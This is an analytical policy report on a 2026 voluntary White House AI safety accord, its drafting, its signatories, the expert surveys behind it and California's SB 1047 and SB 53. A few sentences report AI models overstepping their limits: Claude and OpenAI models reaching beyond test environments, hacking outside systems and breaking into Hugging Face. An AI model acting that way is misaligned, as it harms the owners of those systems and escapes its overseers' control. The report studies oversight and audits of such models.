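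The accord has no penalties, originally had no dates, and sets no standard for how strong the controls must be. The internal team and the auditor check whether controls operate "as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. ISO 14001 audits have a similar limitation. The four layers also omit a level of risk at which a company must stop, which the Seoul commitments included, and the public safety reports that companies promised the White House in 2023.

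### A draft written in about a week

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Semafor and Politico. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the Semafor report, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent out a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests.

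According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Semafor relied on one source for the story and had two others confirm it. Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials had also helped to shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so there may be fewer than eight separate sources, but both accounts give Zuckerberg the leading role.

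The accord therefore took at most nine days from first idea to signature, while the White House commitments of 2023 took 78 days from the first meeting with chief executives. No draft is public, so we cannot know whether anyone asked for penalties, dates or publication and then gave way. But six companies, including rivals on both sides of the industry's argument about slowing down, could hardly have negotiated a demanding text in so little time.

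### Six signatories and two absentees

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed in place of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The White House's later statement lists Musk's company as SpaceX.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Their reasons are unknown. A general reluctance to make promises is unlikely to explain it, because both companies had signed the White House, Bletchley and Seoul texts and published safety frameworks. Microsoft had also agreed in May to testing by the US and UK institutes.

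One guess is that the short drafting period explains their absence. A large company's lawyers may want more than a few days to study a promise about its board, particularly one drafted by a competitor. Another possible reason is that Bezos is not Amazon's chief executive, though Brockman's signature shows that a company didn't need to send its chief executive.

Whatever their reasons, two of the largest companies could attend the lunch and leave without signing. That suggests officials weren't applying much pressure that day, unlike during the summer's model reviews. It also counts against a simple version of the cost explanation, which predicts that any company already doing most of what a promise requires will sign it.

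### The deadlines of 3 December

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the administration's work on AI. Its heads are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It is an odd body to supervise the accord, because its purposes include preventing "overregulation", according to an AFP story based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

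The force met the six companies on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, and the White House published dates for the commitments that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of the table below shows what the dates leave unresolved.

| Deadline | Commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can delay a launch |
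| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the full controls must be in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its promises | What the committee must do if it finds a failure |

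The deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. A board committee could also hold its first review in January without an audit report, since no audit has to be complete by then.

The White House said the companies "will aim" to adopt the measures (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term nobody has defined, and there is no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

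Dates make the accord easier to enforce under consumer-protection law than it was in September, because a promise to hire an auditor by a certain day is much more specific than a promise to develop "robust" controls. But the phrase "will aim" gives a company some defence. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the force and attended the December meeting, so he should know what the companies agreed to do.

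No deadline has passed yet, so there is no record of compliance. The first deadlines will be easy to meet formally. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" seems broad enough to cover organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which already test some companies' models. A company that has a contract with one of them might need to do little more than extend it.

### What the auditor may see, say and delay

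The value of the third layer depends on terms that the accord leaves to the companies.

Independence is the most basic of these. Each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. But for financial audits, US law requires a listed company's independent audit committee to appoint the auditor, bars the auditor from selling the same client many kinds of consulting, and has a public board inspect the auditor's work. The accord contains none of these rules, so an AI company could replace an auditor that was too critical with a gentler one. The board committee might prevent this if it controlled the appointment, but a founder who controls the shareholders' votes ultimately decides who sits on the board.

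Like the government institutes, an auditor would need access to versions of a model without safeguards. It would also need access to models that only employees use, because some of the accidents that led to the accord happened before release. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so a strict reading would give auditors early access, but companies are not obliged to read it that way.

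Neither the auditor nor the board committee it reports to has to tell the public or the government anything. The companies have not even promised to name their auditors. Some findings would be dangerous to publish, but a summary of whether the controls worked rarely would be. Without a summary, customers cannot tell a company that passed its audit from one that failed and carried on.

The timing of the audit could matter most to companies. Suppose an audit costs $5 million in fees and staff time. If it must finish before a model's launch and delays the launch by four weeks, at the $10 million a week used in earlier examples, the total cost rises to $45 million. The accord doesn't require an audit before launch, so companies can finish it afterward and pay only the $5 million.

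Auditors also need standards to measure against. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points to one existing framework for AI safety audits, which the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. The six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so in both cases the companies being audited help set the standards.

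### Supporters and sceptics

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding". David Sacks, who had helped stall the June order, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

Other supporters were more restrained. Amodei, who has called for slower development, signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as adding that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg, who has distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown, also called the accord a start, but the two men probably have different next steps in mind.

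In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed a voluntary White House document as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. He noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. He called the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", apparently meaning the accord. Basu was more sceptical and summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*".

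### Why the companies signed

Much of the evidence suggests that the companies accepted the accord quickly because it added little to their costs. A signatory wrote the draft, the others accepted it within days, and it left every expensive detail for later. Deutscher reports that the six companies had already implemented several of the practices, and that top developers already had controls like those in the first layer.

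The accord's other three layers, which are internal checks, outside audits and board oversight, fit that explanation less well. Stelling and colleagues had found this kind of governance weak in most companies' safety frameworks. Such checks can restrain executives, so a company that cared only about avoiding burdens would have preferred to leave them out.

Specialists had long asked for outside audits, and surveys have measured their support. The expert explanation can therefore account for the choice of measures, but it explains their terms poorly, since specialists who want audits generally also want auditors to have independence and proper access. The accord seems to have adopted the experts' idea without the conditions that would have made it burdensome for developers.

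Reputation helps to explain why companies accepted any new checks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation. On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies were unusually open about the reputational motive. They wrote in the accord that they should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and Huang said at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned".

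The same incidents made regulation more likely. In August, the administration was considering a national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that oversees American stockbrokers. Trump telephoned Zuckerberg about it in the week of 17 August, and Zuckerberg raised objections, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which cites Business Insider. He argued that its appointees should share the president's light-touch approach, but didn't ask Trump to drop the plan. About six weeks later, after a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Zuckerberg drafted a voluntary alternative. This sequence is good circumstantial evidence that he wanted to influence any future rules.

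It is less clear how much the companies had to fear. Constantin (2026) observed in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that every binding review proposed in Washington had been made voluntary, and that industry would run either version of the new regulator. On the morning of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Shortly before the lunch, Gold (2026) predicted in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the visiting executives would be celebrated rather than reprimanded.

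The larger threat to companies was future legislation. Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that data centres were unpopular, congressional elections were five weeks away, and industry leaders were preparing for Democrats to win control. The accord states that its measures may eventually become law. A company that expects legislation benefits from having written the text that lawmakers might start from.

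National-security demand explains less about the accord than it did about the testing agreements. The accord does name cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and an intelligence chief now leads the force that oversees it. But under the accord the auditors' findings go to company boards, and a government that wanted to know what models could do would have asked for those findings itself.

### The antitrust suit

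Eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers sued four of the signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

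US antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to delay new models would be legally risky, because it would limit what customers could buy. A promise that each company will hire an auditor and set up a board committee is much safer, because each remains free to launch whatever it likes. The accord contains only the second kind of promise, so legal caution might explain why it has no rule for stopping development. If so, the omission is weaker evidence that the companies wanted a promise that was easy to keep.

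The law is probably not the whole explanation, because the accord could have repeated the formula from the 2024 Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies promised there to stop if risks became intolerable, but each chose its own threshold and would act alone. The suit may still have made lawyers more nervous about such language than they were in 2024. Neither Meta nor Nvidia is a defendant, which may have made it easier for Zuckerberg and Huang to organise a joint text.

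The signatories' regular meetings could carry more legal risk than the accord itself. If the six companies agreed that no model should launch until its audit was complete, safety specialists would probably approve, but a plaintiff could call it a coordinated delay. The FTC chairman's presence on the task force may reassure companies about government enforcement, but private customers could still sue.

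According to Faisal, the force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. An industry body with written procedures may be a safer place for rivals to talk than a White House lunch. But the forum's membership differs from the accord's. At the end of 2024 it included Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, and lacked Nvidia and xAI, which did.

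## What experts agreed on, compared with what companies signed

Specialists in AI safety endorsed outside audits of AI models more than three years before six companies promised to hire auditors in the September 2026 accord. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that asked 92 experts what leading developers should do, and 51 (55.4%) answered. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023 and closed 74 days before the White House announced its first commitments, so the wording of those commitments cannot have influenced the answers.

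The experts rated 50 statements about "AGI labs", meaning companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks). One statement was that labs should commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models. The scale ran from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Fewer than 40 people answered each of the 20 optional statements.

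On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices had the support of 98%:

- assessing risks before deployment
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- outside audits of models
- red-teaming by outsiders
- restrictions on how people can use powerful models
- monitoring models after deployment
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

Only one statement, that labs should notify each other before deploying powerful models, failed to win a majority (42.1%).

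These results are good evidence for the expert explanation. The first four practices on the list appear in some form in the White House commitments. About half of the respondents worked for AI developers, so executives could have heard the same advice from their own staff before officials asked for commitments. If specialists had already persuaded their companies, we would expect those companies to sign quickly. Schuett and colleagues describe a similar path from practice to law, in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them and legislators finally make them compulsory.

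But Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. They did not specify how long an audit should last, what auditors should see or whether a bad result should stop a launch, so two people who strongly agreed with audits might have had very different audits in mind. They also did not ask experts to choose between practices.

### Later studies

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Only six of the experts (7.9%) came from industry, so the study helps to check whether support for these measures depends on developers' staff.

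Between 62% and 87% of the experts, depending on the risk, thought that outside audits before deployment would work. The figures were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment, and 70% to 91% for reporting incidents and sharing security information. When the experts picked a combination of up to ten measures, more than 40% included each of these three. Support was lower, at 51% to 78%, for thresholds that a third party sets and that force a company to halt.

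Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. The experts therefore endorsed much stronger versions of the measures than any company has signed.

Few studies since then have measured support for particular practices. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers protect their software against very well-resourced attackers and quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. These recommendations are the consensus of the people who wrote them, not a survey result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 93% of 42 cybersecurity experts favoured mandatory rules on cyber risks from AI. The question was about rules in general, and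 campaigners at the Future of Life Institute supported the survey. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) says the survey closed on 15 July, just before news of the break-in at Hugging Face.

Other large surveys covered different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts but ranked dangers rather than remedies. Pew Research Center (2025) found that experts and the public both worried that regulation would fall short. The 2023 survey is old, but it is still the best source for comparing many specific practices.

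### Eleven practices in three texts

The table below lists eleven practices that more than 85% of respondents supported in 2023, ordered by the likely added burden on developers. The order is a judgement based on what leading developers already did in spring 2023, as far as Schuett and colleagues could tell from public documents, and on whether a practice could delay a launch, expose secrets or take a decision away from executives.

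"Full" means the text promises roughly what the survey statement describes. "Partial" means it promises a narrower or optional version, or lets the company set the standard. "Absent" means it contains no such promise. Doubtful entries have a question mark. The coding ignores hedges that apply to a whole document, such as its voluntary status, and uses the July version of the White House text.

| Likely added cost | Practice | Experts who agreed | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 |
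|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Red-teaming by outsiders | 98% | Full | Full | Partial? |
| Low | Monitoring deployed models and their uses | 98% | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Low | Risk assessment before deployment | 98% | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Low | Bug bounties | 94% | Full | Full | Absent |
| Medium | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 98% | Full | Full | Full? |
| Medium | Publishing the results of risk assessments | 86% | Full? | Partial | Absent |
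| Medium | Internal audit team that reports to the board | 86% | Absent | Absent | Full? |
| Medium | Reporting accidents and near misses | 96% | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| High | Outside audits of models before deployment | 98% | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| High | Security that can stop a foreign state | 88% | Partial | Partial | Absent? |
| High | Pausing development of dangerous models | 92% | Absent | Partial? | Absent |

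Most of the doubtful entries concern the accord, because it is so short. Its controls must monitor what a model can do, which presumably requires tests, but the accord doesn't name any. An auditor might red-team a company's safeguards or might only read documents. The survey statement on internal audit specified a team independent of senior management, which the accord doesn't clearly guarantee. The accord also covers cybersecurity, though it seems to focus more on models that hack than on theft of model weights.

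The White House entry on publication is doubtful because the commitments cover publishing safety results but not explaining why the company accepts the remaining risks, which the survey item also required.

The most important entry is the Seoul promise to pause, which is close to the survey statement. The survey statement also doesn't specify who decides when a model is too dangerous. The table marks the promise as partial because it applies only "in the extreme" and depends on each company's own thresholds, but a reader could reasonably call it full.

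### Which practices companies weakened

The texts include none of the three high-cost practices in full. The low-cost and medium-cost practices each have 5 full entries out of 12. Expert support doesn't explain the difference, because on average 93% of respondents supported the high-cost practices and 92% the medium-cost ones.

The clearest contrast is between pausing and bug bounties. Of the experts, 74.5% strongly agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, compared with 54.9% for bounties. Yet the White House text included bounties and not pausing, which suggests that expert opinion did not determine its contents.

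Incident reporting was among the most highly rated measures in the study by Uuk and colleagues, and 76.5% of the 2023 respondents strongly agreed with it. Yet in 2023 the companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information, and the accord does not require them to report incidents.

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, companies' failure to adopt one costly, popular practice shifted the odds by a factor of 8 towards the cost explanation. Three such omissions should shift them by far less than 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, because the same companies signed all three texts, so the omissions aren't independent. Most of the entries are also partial, which the expert explanation could account for if specialists got the principle into the texts but not the details.

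The result also depends on how the measures are ranked by cost. Tests for dangerous capabilities need scarce specialists, so some people would put them in the high-cost group. That group would then have 3 full entries out of 12 and the medium-cost group 2 out of 9, and the difference between the two would disappear. The tests are in the medium-cost group here because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already working on them when the survey took place. The comparison between bounties and pausing does not depend on this choice.

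Among the practices that were easier to adopt, the effort required doesn't predict well which ones companies committed to. Monitoring deployed models would have taken little extra work, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did it, and it had 98% support. Both facts would lead one to expect it in the White House text, but the text doesn't mention it. Officials may not have asked for it.

Some promises that required little of companies had no measured expert support. The White House text included watermarks and using AI on problems such as climate change. Neither was among the survey's 50 statements, and no respondent added either when Schuett and colleagues asked which practices were missing, although respondents suggested 50 others. This slightly favours the explanation that companies signed what required little of them, but the survey was about very powerful AI, and misinformation specialists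 might have ranked watermarks near the top.

### Why audits appear in every text

Outside audits are the only high-cost practice in all three texts, always in a weaker form than the experts endorsed. Under the White House commitments, outsiders took part in red-teaming. Under the Seoul text, companies used outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under the accord, auditors check a company's controls but don't have to finish before a launch. The audits in the study by Uuk and colleagues would have given auditors technical access, such as the ability to fine-tune the model.

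Reputational benefit may explain why companies kept the audits but weakened their terms. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a June 2026 poll, found that 89% of US adults supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, while only 9% thought industry-drafted rules were mainly designed to protect the public. A company that wants trust therefore has good reason to bring in an outside auditor, and most customers will never learn how much the auditor was allowed to see.

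Companies also disclose little about existing outside reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that their safety reports often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with few details of the methods. In 2023, 89.5% of experts who answered the question wanted developers to publish the results of outside scrutiny, or at least a summary.

A company can also adopt a practice in a written policy without committing itself to much. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorted the provisions of OpenAI's safety framework by whether they demanded, requested, encouraged or allowed an action, and reached the conclusion in its title. Measuring experts' support for "having a framework" would reveal very little about whether they approved of such a document.

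Telling governments about new models had much weaker support than outside audits. In 2023, 72.5% of experts agreed that developers should notify a state actor before deploying a powerful model, and the practice ranked 46th out of 50 by average rating. But Defense One reported that by June 2026 the US government was asking for a month of early access. Experts who wanted outside audits may have accepted a government institute as the auditor, so their views are compatible with testing agreements. However, national-security demand, rather than expert opinion, explains why a security agency became so central to the system.

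### Experts who work for the companies

The expert explanation requires expert opinion to be distinct from company opinion, but the two overlap a good deal. Twenty-five of the 51 respondents worked for AI developers. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 were at Google DeepMind. Another named respondent, Holden Karnofsky, was then at the funder Open Philanthropy and later led Anthropic's work on the policy that removed the company's unconditional promise to pause.

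Schuett and colleagues drew some of their statements from what developers already did or planned to do. Uuk and colleagues also used company documents, and they cite the White House commitments as a source for outside audits. Expert opinion therefore matched the signed texts partly because the studies and the texts shared some sources.

Developers' staff supported the 50 practices more strongly than other respondents did. Their mean rating was 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. But they were less supportive of several practices that would restrict a company or expose it to officials.

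| Practice | Mean rating, developers' staff | Mean rating, others |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing development of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Internal audit | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| Registering large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Outside audits of models | 1.80 | 1.82 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and with 50 practices and so few respondents, some large gaps will arise by chance. Their direction is still what one would expect if staff considered their employers' costs. If they did, the survey understates independent experts' support for the costly practices, and the gap between expert opinion and the signed texts is wider than the first table suggests.

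Company staff who answered the survey supported outside audits as much as other respondents did, so their views cannot explain why companies signed weak audit commitments. Respondents were chosen for their work on safety and governance, whereas the people who sign commitments also have to worry about launch dates and investors.

Experts can also influence companies. Where experts had already persuaded companies to adopt a practice, the table makes low cost look like the reason. This is a serious problem for the low-cost practices. It is less serious for pausing and strong security, because experts have had years to persuade companies to adopt them and have not yet fully succeeded.

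Experts may also favour measures they think companies can carry out. Schuett and colleagues suggested this as one reason for the low support for notifying other labs. But in the study by Uuk and colleagues, at least 91% of experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible, so few seem to have regarded the stronger ones as impossible. Security against foreign states may be an exception, given RAND's doubts about stopping the most capable attackers. Companies may have weakened their promise on security because they could not keep it, however much they spent.

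### Experts propose and costs decide

A combination of the two explanations fits the table better than either alone. On this account, specialists propose most of the measures, and the cost to companies determines which ones they adopt and how fully. Costly measures with strong expert support should then usually appear in a weakened form, because omitting them would look bad and adopting them in full would be expensive. Six of the nine entries for high-cost practices are partial.

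The experts expected something like this. On 5 May 2023, the day after the chief executives visited the White House, 21 of the people invited to take the survey met online to discuss what might stop good practices from spreading. They mentioned that companies might accept lower profits for more safety only if their rivals did the same, that racing made everyone less careful, and that cooperation could break antitrust law. They also worried that lawyers could use a company's risk disclosures against it in court, which would help explain why companies never promised to report every accident, even though almost every expert wanted them to.

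Expert opinion alone also cannot explain when companies adopted some practices. In 2023, 86% of respondents wanted an internal audit team and 81% of those who answered wanted a board risk committee, but Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any leading developer had either. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites another paper in which Schuett argues for internal audit because pausing is so expensive that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their own policies. Both measures appeared in the 2026 accord. Experts had supported them all along, so a more likely reason for the change is the pressure on companies' reputations after that year's accidents. It is also possible that the ideas took three years to spread, in which case the experts had more influence.

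If we explain the commitments by both expert opinion and companies' incentives, we can explain any outcome, because we can attribute the measures included to expert support and say the others were too burdensome for companies. To test this explanation, we need cases in which companies' incentives changed while expert opinion stayed much the same.

Recent audits are one such case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes reviews in which independent evaluators, usually working in a developer's offices, get much the same access as employees to its internal systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first in March 2026, and another at OpenAI in July and August with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. This kind of review is much closer to what experts wanted than the audit in the accord, which OpenAI signed in September.

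OpenAI therefore accepted a stronger audit in practice than it promised in public. It may have had more to gain that summer, when its models had broken into Hugging Face and it needed to show it took the problem seriously. A pilot was also less risky than a general promise. A company can end a pilot if the findings are awkward or the evaluators get in the way, but promising the same access for every future model would cover launches it hasn't planned yet. Companies may be more willing to accept a demanding audit than a lasting obligation to be audited.

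## Laws that would have made similar measures compulsory

In 2024 California's legislature tried to create that kind of lasting obligation with Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, test their models and hire outside auditors every year. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, although all three had promised related measures to the White House and in Seoul. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, 235 days later.

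### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy in its control, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

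Before releasing the model, or using it internally for more than training and evaluation, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not have gone ahead if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance each year, and the developer would have published a redacted copy of the audit report. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

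If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

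Wiener said SB 1047 "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made" (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). That was largely true of the testing and the safety plans. But the Seoul commitments let each company decide which risks are intolerable, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a company had taken an unreasonable risk. Companies also had not promised yearly audits or accepted liability for harm in any voluntary text of the time.

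### Who supported and opposed it

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and states lacked expertise in national security. It listed the voluntary White House commitments of 2023 among the federal efforts already under way, using them as part of its case against a binding state law. It also wrote that its voluntary commitments had "reinforced our existing practices", which comes close to saying that they required little change.

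Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter opposing it, though few start-ups could spend $100 million training a model. Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic obligations on developers who publish their models, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

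Anthropic took a middle position, asking for changes that included removing a proposed Frontier Model Division and the duty on cloud companies to identify large customers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. In August legislators dropped the division and limited the penalties that could be imposed before any harm had occurred, but kept the duty on cloud companies. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden, partly because the required protocols resembled the policies that it, Google and OpenAI already had. It still worried about, among other things, the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to act before any harm. Elon Musk of xAI also publicly backed the bill.

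Experts were also divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it, and Ion Stoica of Berkeley predicted that if it passed, foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year. Nearly all the specialists in the 2023 survey had endorsed outside audits, but a statute requiring them did not get similar support. Experts who favor audits can still disagree about thresholds, liability and which government should enforce the requirement.

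In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He rejected the argument that California had no role, writing that a state-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He cited the US institute's work on national-security guidance as an example of evidence-based policy. The institute had announced its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI a month earlier, so voluntary cooperation was part of the case for waiting, though probably a small part.

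### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to recommend an approach to frontier models. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on the group's report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto and 265 days after its introduction, according to the dates in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

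| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Protocol that must show reasonable care | Published framework describing the company's own approach |
| Dangerous models | No release or wider internal use if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
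| Report on each new model | Compliance statement to the attorney general | Public report, with risk assessments from large developers |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
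| Developers covered | Those whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million |

SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the federal testing agreements do not clearly cover.

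Many of SB 53's weaker terms were late amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists amendments made "to address opposition concerns". These removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

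The removal of the audit requirement is unusually good evidence for the cost explanation. Specialists had endorsed outside audits for years, the governor's experts had emphasised independent evaluation, and the requirement was already in the bill, but legislators took it out after industry objected. This sequence is on record, unlike the bargaining over most voluntary texts.

Company positions softened along with the bill. Anthropic moved from qualified approval of SB 1047 to full support for SB 53, and was the only frontier developer among the committee's listed supporters. Google, Meta and OpenAI were not listed as supporters or opponents. Trade groups still objected, but on narrower grounds. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted a 60-day period to correct violations, more protection for trade secrets and lower penalties for paperwork errors. They also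 wanted the law to cover small developers of powerful models, which matches Newsom's reasoning in the veto message and would have kept large companies from facing duties that smaller rivals did not.

### Whether voluntary frameworks made the law cheaper

The California legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anthropic told lawmakers that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. A company can meet the duty to report on a new model by including the required details in its usual system card. Twelve companies had already published frameworks before Newsom signed the bill, so this part of the law required little more of most of them.

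Existing practice cannot be the whole explanation, because the safety protocols in SB 1047 also resembled company frameworks, and three of the largest developers still opposed that bill. Voluntary practice had made a plan easier to write in both 2024 and 2025, but in 2025 legislators also removed the requirements that companies were not already meeting. The frameworks may therefore have made the law less ambitious as well as easier to pass.

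The penalty is also small compared with the cost of delay. If delay costs $10 million a week, as in earlier examples, a $1 million penalty equals the cost of about 17 hours. A developer that cared only about the fine would rather break its framework than postpone a launch by a day. But critics and investors could point to a violation of the law, which is more embarrassing than a broken promise, and that may matter more than the money.

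SB 53 lets a company lower its own standards, but a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore still drop its promise to pause. The requirement to justify changes does add something, because other developers had earlier weakened their frameworks without clear justification.

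### The European code

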